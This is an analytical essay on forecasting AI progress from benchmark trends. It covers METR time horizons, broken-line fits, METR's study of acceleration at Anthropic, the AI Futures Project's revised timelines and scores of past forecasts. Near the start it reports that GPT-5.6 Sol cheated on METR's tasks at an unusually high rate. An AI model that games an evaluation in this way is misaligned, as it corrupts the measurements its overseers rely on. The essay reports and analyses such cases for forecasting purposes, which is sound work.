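One quiet month gives 1.2, about as much evidence as the Opus 4.6 figure gave in the other direction, and four give almost 2.

This holds only if a better model would have shown up on the chart, and in 2026 it might not have. Claude Mythos Preview, added in May, was already at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. The June test of GPT-5.6 Sol gave no usable point for the trend because the model cheated, and METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested in the same software. METR's updated results didn't appear until November. A forecaster who treated the lack of a better result in those six months as evidence would have got a Bayes factor of 2.7 for a slowdown, even though the test was the main reason for it.

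Evaluators also choose which models to measure, and companies control some of the access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. There is no sign that those teams suppressed a result, but a forecaster can't assume that the published models are a random sample. If models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings and only those above it are published, the average published result is 0.32 doublings above the trend. At the rate since 2023, that equals six weeks of progress, and it would appear even if the trend had not accelerated.

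Unreleased models can also affect how forecasters interpret a new result. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's study of Anthropic included three internal models that were better than any public one. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace before or after, but he argues that the internal models rule this out. Forecasters who saw only the public results had fewer data points after the jump, which are the points that distinguish a single jump from a faster trend.

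## Deciding whether the rate of progress has changed

One high result is weak evidence that the trend has become faster, but several in a row can be strong evidence. By late 2026, many forecasters believed that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and some thought it had sped up again after October 2025. To check such a claim, an analyst compares how well a straight line and a line with a bend fit the results.

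### Fitting a line that bends

A broken-line fit has two slopes and a break date:

$$y_i = a + b\,t_i + c\,\max(0,\;t_i-t_b) + \text{error}_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the result of model $i$, either an ECI score or the logarithm of a time horizon, and $t_i$ is its release date. The slope is $b$ before the break date $t_b$ and $b+c$ after it. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because setting $c = 0$ gives the straight line, so a better fit alone does not show that the rate of progress changed. The evidence for a change depends on how large $c$ is compared with its standard error.

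If $n$ models are spread evenly over a window of length $L$, scatter around the line by $\sigma$, and the break falls a fraction $f$ of the way through, that standard error is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{L}\sqrt{\frac{3}{n\,f^3(1-f)^3}}$$

If the break is halfway through the window, the standard error of the change in slope is four times that of a single slope fitted to the same points. So data that give a fairly precise estimate of the average rate of progress can still give a poor estimate of a change in it.

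The earlier examples used 11 models over 2.7 years with a scatter of 0.4 doublings. If the trend breaks in the middle of that period, the standard error of the change in its rate is 0.62 doublings a year. If horizons were doubling every six months before the break, they would have to double every 3.7 months afterwards for the change to be significant at the usual 95% level. If the break comes three-quarters of the way through, they would have to double every 3.1 months, so the recent changes that forecasters care about most are also the hardest to detect.

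### Choosing the break after seeing the data

That calculation assumes the analyst knew the break date in advance. Usually the analyst looks for the date where the bend is sharpest, and random scatter around a straight line will produce a fairly sharp bend somewhere.

If the analyst can place the break anywhere in the middle 70% of the record, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time can give one up to 19% of the time, according to a standard upper bound for the largest of many overlapping tests. To bring the false alarm rate back to 5%, the analyst should require a change of about 2.5 standard errors instead of 2. In the example with the break in the middle, the later doubling time would then have to be 3.4 months or less to count as a change.

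It is also easy to find a cause for whichever date the search produces. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* compares a straight line with a broken one on METR's data. One commenter on the post preferred to attribute the bend to a reinforcement learning method published in 2024, and added that the break could safely move as late as mid-2024 if that made more sense of the history. He may well be right about the cause, but if it helps to choose the date, the date can't count as evidence for it.

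The recent slope is often estimated from very few models. When METR first suggested, in March 2025, that horizons might be doubling every three to five months, the estimate was based on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Suppose six models are spread over a year, scatter around the trend by 0.4 doublings, and give a doubling time of four months. If the scatter is also estimated from those six points, the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from about 2.6 to 8.4 months, which includes the old doubling time of seven months.

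Tomas Korenblit later fitted the broken line that the reanalysis of METR's data had left out to save computing time. His fit put the break in early 2024, with a slope more than seven times as steep afterward, but the broken line and the alternative curve fitted almost equally well. The broken line got 64% of the stacking weight, which is its share in the blend of the two curves that best predicts held-out results. Korenblit said this leaned toward the broken line but wasn't a clear win for it.

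### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports the best-known change in the rate of progress. Using results up to December 2025, it found that the best ECI score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. That is about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence that progress had sped up, relative to a single line through the data since 2023, on three of its four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon and an index built from mathematics benchmarks.

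Two separate straight lines did best across those three metrics, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. But several other accelerating curves also did well on each metric, so Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

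A fit that doesn't allow for a one-time jump will treat it as faster growth. If horizons jump by one doubling in the middle of a 2.7-year window and otherwise grow at a constant rate, a straight line fitted to the whole window will overstate that rate by 0.56 doublings a year. A forecaster who extends the line will add about half a doubling too many for each year of the forecast.

Lewis points out that benchmarks depend heavily on the models of their time, so the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and METR's horizons may come from a shared flaw in measurement. For example, scaling up training on problems that a program can check would have accelerated every metric at about the same time, whether or not AI had improved as much at other work. So there is good evidence that test scores began rising faster, but weaker evidence that usefulness accelerated as much.

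The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, keeps its own measurements of the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). Two later models exceeded even the faster trend.

The cut in doubling time makes progress 1.7 times as fast. After one year, though, the horizons predicted by the two rates differ by only a factor of two, which is about the error in measuring one strong model. The two later models are therefore fairly good evidence against the 8-month trend, but much weaker evidence for a third, even faster trend. They came from the same generation and were tested on the same tasks, so a one-off jump would explain both results.

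### METR's study of Anthropic

The strongest evidence for a second speed-up comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR's report of 5 November 2026 uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgement is that progress is about twice as fast as before, with the range of 1.3 to 3 mentioned earlier. That range is wider than the interval because it also covers doubts about whether the index measures the right thing. METR had expected no large acceleration, since returns to research tend to diminish and progress had depended on growing computing power. METR reports that most of the project's staff came to accept the figure of about two, though some disagreement remained.

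Chance alone is unlikely to explain the speed-up. If METR chose October 2025 because the scores seemed to bend there, the interval is too narrow, but correcting for this lowers its bottom end only from 1.5 to about 1.4. Errors that the interval doesn't account for are a bigger concern. METR suspects that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the measured one, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, as Infobae notes. The speed-up could also be larger than measured, since METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI has at times understated the growth in real-world effects.

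### What the unreleased models add

*Over eight months of progress in two*, a post from the spring, analysed the unusually high score of Claude Mythos Preview. A commenter replied that Claude Opus 4.7, a public Anthropic model, had stayed on the earlier straight-line trend. Another possible explanation for Mythos's score, then, is that it was a much larger model and its size gave a gain that wouldn't repeat.

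The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists the three internal models mentioned earlier as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a technical report published with the model, had put the acceleration ratio at 1.7. Including the new models raised it to 1.9. The increase is modest, but the new models all come after Mythos, so they are evidence against a single jump.

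The three models were all finished within about four months by one company, and they probably share most of their training methods. A single improvement could have raised all three scores, so they count for less than three independent results. Adding internal models to a public trend can also introduce a dating error. If the internal models are dated by the end of training and the public ones by release, a two-month delay between training and release makes the internal models look more than two ECI points better than they should, given a trend of 14 points a year.

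### Measured acceleration and guessed cause

The figure of 1.9 measures how fast scores rose but can't show the cause, because the scores would look the same whether it was AI assistance, more staff or better training data. METR's separate estimate of AI's share, "perhaps" about 80%, is based on interviews, surveys and internal data, and on ruling out faster growth in training compute. The 80% applies to October 2026 and not to the whole year, because METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

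The surveys add little evidence about whether the rate of progress has changed. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These were informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, and METR treated them as very weak evidence.

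The speed-up due to AI is 1 plus the excess over the old pace multiplied by AI's share of that excess. METR's central figures are an excess of 0.9 and a share of 80%, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. (The 1.7 in the Haiku system card is a separate estimate of the total speed-up.) If the total is only 1.3 and AI causes half of the excess, AI's contribution is a factor of 1.15. If the total is 3 and the share is 80%, it is 2.6. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, which is consistent with the low case.

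Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can check the total much better than the share. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages. Its cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and it had also refused a few requests for data. METR was free to publish its conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much".

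According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR compared a risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report understated the acceleration. The difference also matters for safety policy, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra interprets the two documents to mean that the company has already crossed it.

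### One company or the whole field

Faster progress at Anthropic doesn't necessarily mean that the frontier is advancing faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raises the same problem about revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026. As the company made up more of the total, growth in total AI revenue rose gradually towards Anthropic's longer-term rate of tenfold a year. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep that up once it has no more market share to take from OpenAI.

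A total can speed up in this way even if none of its parts does. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 9 that triples every year, while another starts with revenue of 1 that grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.

Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up, and a company's rate of progress should fall once it leads. Revenue poses a similar problem, although capability scores don't add up the way revenue does. Anthropic's recent models are among the best available, so catching up can explain some of the past year's pace but is a poor basis for forecasting next year's.

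Public results will help to decide this. If the whole field has sped up from 14 ECI points a year to 1.9 times that, the best public score should be about 6 points above the old trend line after half a year, which is more than the 4-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. If the best public score stays on the old line through mid-2027, either only Anthropic sped up or companies are not releasing their best models.

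### How AI Futures Project changed its forecast

Few forecasters changed their dates as much over this period as the members of the AI Futures Project. Their sequence of dates is easy to misread because their headline milestone also changed. Until August 2026 it was the automated coder. In November it was a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without any AI.

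| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | automated coder | late 2029 | – |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 | – |
| August 2026 | automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Between August and November, Kokotajlo's forecast for the same milestone moved by at least a year, and Lifland's moved by about three years. Comparing only the headline dates would make Kokotajlo's forecast look almost unchanged. Both sets of forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

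The group's comparisons with its own AI 2027 scenario need the same care. In August, Lifland and colleagues found that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that events were five months ahead of the scenario. The August figure summarises many of the scenario's predictions, while the November figure covers only how much AI is speeding up AI research.

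The METR report was the biggest reason for the change. The group converted it into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI. Under the group's own model, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 had been less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive.

### Keeping only the simulations that match

The AI Futures Model runs many simulated histories, each with different values for its uncertain inputs. To take METR's finding into account, the group kept those inputs' distributions as they were and threw away every history that didn't match the speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. The remaining histories give the new forecast:

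$$P(\text{SAR by }t \mid \text{match})=\frac{\text{matching histories with an SAR by }t}{\text{all matching histories}}$$

This is Bayesian updating done by discarding the simulated histories that don't match the new finding. Suppose 50 of 1,000 histories reach an SAR in 2027. If 20 of those 50 match the finding, and only 16 of the other 950 do, the chance of an SAR in 2027 rises from 5% to 56% (20 of the remaining 36). The forecast changes because histories with slow progress drop out, without anyone re-estimating the inputs by hand.

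The filtered model gives a median of February 2027, three months after the group published it. Lifland and colleagues give two reasons why this is earlier than the estimates from their simpler methods. First, research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, is already high in the histories that pass the filter. In the median one, AI had matched a median human researcher by September 2026. Second, in the full model, further automation speeds up research again, an effect the simple extrapolations leave out.

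When the group added a condition that the speed-up due to AI had been 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. The November figure is fixed at 1.7, so a higher May figure implies slower growth between the two dates, even though it also means AI was already helping by then. If the excess over the old pace rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in those six months, it doubled every 3.3 months, and a tenfold speed-up (an illustrative level, not the definition of an SAR) would come about 12 months after November. If the excess rose from 0.1 instead, it doubled every 2.1 months, and a tenfold speed-up would come after about 8 months. The May figure helps because a single dated observation constrains the level of the speed-up but not its growth rate.

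| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model, filtered on November 2026 only | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Gain in software research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Staff's self-reported speed-up, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

The second row has two dates because the result depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. In the third row, the date is July if there was no meaningful automation a year earlier, and December if the staff's own reports are accurate. A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson also points to 2027, but only if better software can keep accelerating progress without more hardware.

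Almost all of these methods give dates within a year of each other, but most use data from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong in the same way. The linear extrapolation of research taste is probably the most informative. It gives a date of 2027 for an SAR even though it assumes no further acceleration, so the case for a date much earlier than the group's August forecast doesn't depend on a feedback loop speeding up progress.

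### Overdue, and perhaps too large

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these revisions but thinks people should have made most of them months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been describing a faster pace, and six weeks before METR's report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Someone who accepted that estimate only had to move from "at least 1.5" to 1.9, which should not change a forecast by years.

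A company's statement about its own pace is weaker evidence than an outside team's finding, particularly when the company is about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was. But METR's figure also relies on Anthropic's data and index, so the outside check adds more confidence than information. Mowshowitz's complaint seems mostly right for anyone who had ignored the system cards.

He also worries that some forecasters now overshoot by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The excess-movement test can't show whether the group overreacted, because no single revision is large enough to fail it.

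A further problem lies in the filtering. When a model gives less than 4% to something that then happens, either an unlikely thing has happened or the model is wrong. Filtering assumes the former. Suppose a forecaster had put a 5% chance on the model's structure being badly wrong, and thought that in that case a speed-up of 1.7 had a 30% chance. After METR's report, the chance that the structure is wrong becomes

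$$\frac{0.05\times0.30}{0.05\times0.30+0.95\times0.04}\approx 28\%$$

In all the surviving histories, the speed-up comes from extreme values of the model's inputs. If the real cause was something outside the model, such as a one-time improvement in training data, those inputs are not extreme and the fast growth simulated from them won't happen. If the model instead lacks some feedback that is already speeding up progress, growth could be faster than simulated. The group checked both the inputs and the structure of its model for reasons why it had missed, but reached no strong conclusion.

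Filtering on 1.7 also treats a rough figure as exact. Suppose the model's central estimate for November had been 1.2, with the same uncertainty on a logarithmic scale as the METR-based figure. The best combined estimate would then be about 1.4, and filtering on that would keep slower histories and give a later date. This gives the model's estimate as much weight as METR's evidence, which is a lot of weight for a model that may be broken.

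The paper forecasts an SAR at some point in 2027 but doesn't adopt the February date. That date is still useful because it can be tested soon. Suppose the filtered model gives a 50% chance of an SAR by the end of February 2027 and the simpler methods give 10%. If there is none by then, the result favours the simpler methods by a factor of 1.8.

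## How accurate trend-based forecasts have been

Nobody can yet score the filtered model's February 2027 date, but several older forecasts have come due.

### How to score a forecast

For an indicator that grows exponentially, a convenient unit of error is the doubling:

$$e=\log_2\frac{\text{actual value}}{\text{forecast value}}$$

A positive error means the forecast was too low. Multiplying an error in doublings by the doubling time converts it into days or months. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so forecasters usually measure errors in those scores in percentage points instead.

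When forecasts include uncertainty bands, another check is how often outcomes fall inside them. About 90% of outcomes should fall inside 90% bands, but a short record can hardly test this. Three outcomes would all fall inside 73% of the time if the bands were well calibrated, and 22% of the time if the bands covered only 60% of outcomes. A forecaster can also pass this test by drawing very wide bands.

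An elaborate method should also beat a simple rule, such as "nothing changes" or "the last slope continues". Forecasters measure this as skill:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{typical error of the method}}{\text{typical error of the simple rule}}$$

A skill of zero means that the method adds nothing to the rule, and a negative skill means that the rule did better.

Few AI forecasts can be checked yet, so researchers often rely on backtests. These can overstate a method's accuracy even when the analyst is honest. The analyst already knows the outcome and may pick a curve, starting year or benchmark that fits it. Trying several methods and keeping the best one can also overstate accuracy, as can later information that leaks into the data, for example through corrected scores. *AI forecasting in 2026* makes this criticism of papers claiming that AI systems can match the best human forecasters,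 because those papers used questions whose answers were already known.

### Six methods and three benchmarks

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) includes both a backtest and forecasts for January 2026, so readers can compare the two.

Their six methods predict a model's benchmark score from either its release date or the computing power used to train it. Two do this directly with an S-curve. The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability, then an S-curve to convert that measure into a score. The measure is either PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results on many benchmarks, or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers.

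For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They forecast each group after the first by fitting each method to all earlier groups. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for frontier models across six benchmarks, where a perfect score is 1.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
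| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method was off by about 8 percentage points. Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method, which predicts Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, because nearly all public frontier models have an Elo rating. It has a skill score of 24% relative to predicting benchmark scores directly from release date.

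Some of that advantage may be luck. The six errors average 0.12. If all six methods were equally good and chance moved each measured error by about 0.03, the lowest of the six would still be about 0.08. This calculation overstates the effect of chance because it treats the errors as independent, when all six methods were tested on the same models. The test windows were also short, as Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge. Some covered only two months, while their real forecasts reached almost a year ahead.

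Those forecasts covered SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs to fix), Cybench (tasks from professional hacking competitions) and RE-Bench. The first two benchmarks each had one forecast for models in a simple scaffold and another for models in the best public scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the forecasters' own simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one.

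The table compares their best-setup forecasts with the record scores at the end of 2025, taken from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The table also gives the median forecast of 421 survey respondents from about the same time. RE-Bench has only one trend forecast, which used METR's results from modest setups.

| Benchmark | Best score, start of 2025 | Trend forecast for January 2026 | Survey median for end of 2025 | Best score, end of 2025 |
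|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend forecasts were more accurate than a forecast of no change on all three benchmarks, but their root-mean-square error was about 17 points, nearly twice the backtest's 9.5. The individual errors were 6 points, 16 points and, for RE-Bench, 24 points, measured as a percentage of the highest score the method allows.

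Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the new reasoning models. The forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench were indeed too low, but the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high, possibly because the fitted curve rises towards 100%. If some problems are faulty or practically unsolvable, scores will level off below that, and a ceiling of 90% could by itself lower the forecast by several points.

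They also forecast lower scores for the simple scaffold, 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench. These forecasts can't be checked against record scores, which come from much better setups.

The central forecast for RE-Bench was that AI would match the human expert baseline, a score of 1, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 at least a year before the central date, though on only five of the seven tasks, so the comparison is imperfect. The result fell inside the interval, but an interval of almost eight years was of little use to a planner.

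### Two checks against the past

Ho and colleagues tested their capability scale by extending the frontier trend as of the start of September 2024. The extended trend slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. They had deliberately put the cutoff just before reasoning models appeared, and every model that advanced the frontier after it was a reasoning model, so the test was close to a worst case.

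A forecast error that looks small after one year may grow in later years. On this scale, the 2024 speed-up raised the slope from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecast that kept using the earlier slope would be 0.34 units too low after one year and about one unit too low after three, which is about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the inputs to AI rather than its abilities. It projects the total computing power spent on AI, divides it among models of different sizes, and counts how many exceed thresholds such as the EU AI Act's $10^{25}$ training operations. When the method was applied to 2020 to 2023, all 24 historical counts fell inside its 90% intervals.

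All 24 counts fell within their intervals, but this is weaker support than it sounds, because the method was fitted to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the years it was "predicting". In four cases, both the interval and the count were zero. Some others were close to a miss. In 2021, nine models exceeded $10^{23}$ operations, near the bottom of the interval of 8 to 27, and three exceeded $10^{24}$, where the interval's upper limit was three. If the other 20 cases were independent and the intervals well calibrated, there would be only a 12% chance of no misses. But the cases overlap heavily, so the lack of misses doesn't show that the intervals are too wide.

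The 2024 figure is a somewhat better test, because Kumar and Manning left that year out of the fit, though they did use the size of its largest model. Their median estimate was 23 models above $10^{25}$ operations by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had counted 24.

### METR's trend of March 2025

METR originally forecast a one-month horizon around mid-2029, which is still years away. Results from models released since the forecast can show whether AI has followed the projected trend so far.

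The table scores two forecasts a reader could have made in March 2025. One uses METR's long-run trend line, calculated backwards from mid-2029 at 207 days per doubling. The other assumes the most recent trend continues, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes and doubling every 143 days, the rate Kwa and colleagues found for models released in 2024. The first three measured horizons use METR's original tasks, so the later revision of the tasks can't explain the errors there. Opus 4.6 has a figure only for the revised tasks.

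| Model | METR's line | Measured horizon | Error of METR's line | Error if the 2024 slope continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 58 minutes | 110 minutes | 0.9 doublings | 0.8 doublings |
| GPT-5 | 85 minutes | 138 minutes | 0.7 doublings | 0.3 doublings |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 123 minutes | 289 minutes | 1.2 doublings | 0.6 doublings |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 157 minutes | 719 minutes | 2.2 doublings | 1.4 doublings |

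Every model exceeded both forecasts. METR's line was too low by 1.3 doublings on average, or almost nine months of progress at the line's own rate, while the simple rule was too low by 0.8. METR's line has a skill of about −0.6 relative to the simple rule. Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, was at least 2.2 doublings above METR's line, even if it is dated to 8 May 2026, when METR added it to the chart.

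This is partly hindsight, because METR had little confidence in the 2024 slope at the time. But Kwa and colleagues suggested early on that the trend might have become faster. When they added o3 to their paper, they found it above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that ordinary scatter would rarely put a model so far from the line.

The four errors are also much closer to one test than to four, because they come from one line and largely the same tasks.

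### How AI 2027's authors graded it

AI 2027 is a scenario rather than a fitted trend, but it made dated, numerical predictions, partly by extrapolating curves. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that, overall, events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The 65% figure depends on how the graders averaged. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which it considers less informative about AI's abilities. That choice is reasonable, but it has a large effect on the forecast. The scenario put superhuman coders 23 months after its publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, they would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028, and at 84%, after 27 months, in July 2027.

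Individual grades also depended on what counted as the prediction. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve in its published graph. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about \$20 billion, ahead of the predicted \$18 billion, while its valuation reached \$500 billion about four months late. The grade for AI's speed-up of research was very low. Someone writing for the group, in a reply on Second Thoughts, attributed this mostly to a lower estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start, and much less to slow growth since.

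AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The group counted the best result as 74.5%, for Claude Opus 4.1. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's assessment, gives the same model 80% and judges the scenario more favorably, noting that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% in late September. The higher figures presumably come from setups that use more computing power on each problem, so a forecaster who wants a clear verdict has to specify the setup in advance.

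The authors graded their own predictions, first for 2025 and again in August 2026, when Lifland and colleagues put progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. They published a spreadsheet of predictions and outcomes and gave themselves an unflattering overall score, which counts in their favour. But they also chose the categories, the method of averaging and the estimates of quantities that nobody has measured well. The scenario was faster than their median forecasts when they wrote it, so a pace below 100% doesn't by itself mean that their best guesses were too fast.

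### Did people do better than trends?

The survey's median forecast was much more accurate than the trend on RE-Bench and about as accurate on the other two benchmarks in the earlier table. It was nearly exact on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), and too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual).

Many respondents extrapolated trends themselves, so their forecasts don't allow a clean comparison between judgment and trend extrapolation. Epoch AI suspects that people's Cybench forecasts missed partly because they relied on how hard the tasks looked instead of extrapolating. However, Pimpale and colleagues did extrapolate, and their forecast was only four points closer. Familiarity with AI 2027's view of the world didn't prevent errors either. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports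 that three of the group's staff ranked 10th, 16th and 41st, and that their worst results came from overestimating progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

The survey's forecasts were least accurate outside the benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was \$16 billion, but the actual figure was \$30.4 billion, an error of 0.9 doublings in one year. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that even with an up-to-date starting figure and threefold growth, the top of the range many respondents used, the forecast would have been only about \$19 billion.

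A more recent expert forecast soon looked too low. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel what the best 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year, and the panel expected about 3.4 hours. METR already reported 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May. At the growth rate since 2023, the remaining 0.13 doublings would take about two and a half weeks, but the panel had allowed almost eight months. If the figure of about 4 hours given earlier for Claude Mythos Preview is right, AI had already passed the forecast.

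In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected a top score of about 13% by the middle of 2022, but the best model reached about 50%.

### Whether the errors lean one way

Most of these forecasts were too slow, including METR's trend line, Ho and colleagues' forecast for the held-out year, both Cybench forecasts, the revenue forecast, the expert panel's forecast and the MATH forecast. Cotra's January 2026 forecast also looked too low within weeks, and the AI Futures Project's model assigned less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR later reported. The forecasts that were too fast were mostly the pace predicted in AI 2027 and three separate forecasts for SWE-bench Verified (85%, 87% and 88%).

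Those three show why counting misses is misleading. They are three forecasts of nearly the same thing, and one disappointing year on one benchmark spoiled them all. If $n$ errors have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as informative as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.4 independent ones.

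Most of the forecasts that proved too slow missed during two episodes, the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 and the faster progress reported since late 2025. Counting MATH, that makes perhaps three separate tests, and the two recent ones may share causes. If errors were equally likely in either direction, all three would be too slow one time in eight. People also remember surprises better than forecasts that came true, which makes a run like this weaker evidence that trend-based forecasts lean slow. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, could check their error formula on 53 technologies.

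*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, also concludes that the field has too few settled forecasts for calibration. It calls for outside bodies to compare the predictions of influential forecasting models with what happens, as the AI 2027 team has so far done for its own predictions.

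With so few independent tests, the record justifies wider uncertainty ranges and some extra weight on faster trends, but not moving every date earlier by the size of past misses. A line fitted to models since 2023 or 2024 already includes much of the speed-up that made the older lines fail, so subtracting another nine months from its forecast would count much of that speed-up twice.

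## Reading a projection as a prediction

METR's date of mid-2029 for a one-month horizon was a projection, so it depended on an assumption that Kwa and colleagues never promised would hold, but many readers took it as a prediction. Other fields that publish long-range figures have had this problem for decades and have conventions for handling it.

### Conventions in demography, climate science and budgeting

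Demographers calculate future populations from assumed rates of birth, death and migration. In the 1970s, the demographer Nathan Keyfitz pointed out that such a projection can't be wrong unless the arithmetic is, because it is only a calculation of what the assumed rates imply. He also saw that readers use it as a forecast anyway. Statistical offices therefore often publish high, medium and low variants, which let readers see how much the result depends on the assumptions. Keyfitz still thought demographers should give the public an estimate of how far off their figures were likely to be.

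The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines a projection as a possible future path of some quantity that depends on assumptions that may or may not come true. The label is meant to keep readers from treating the warming in a high-emissions scenario as the expected outcome, but they often do so anyway. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that people were calling one such scenario "business as usual".

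The US Congressional Budget Office calculates its baseline as if current law will generally stay in place, even when most observers expect Congress to change it. In early 2012 the baseline included the expiry of large tax cuts at the end of the year, and Congress then extended most of them. The baseline was a poor prediction of the deficit, but lawmakers could use it as a fixed point for measuring the cost of a bill, and the office did not have to guess how they would vote.

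An AI forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown is most like the budget baseline, because the assumption is about what companies and governments will decide. The forecast can show how much time a slowdown policy would gain and still be a bad prediction if that policy is likely to be adopted.

### How the condition and the band get lost

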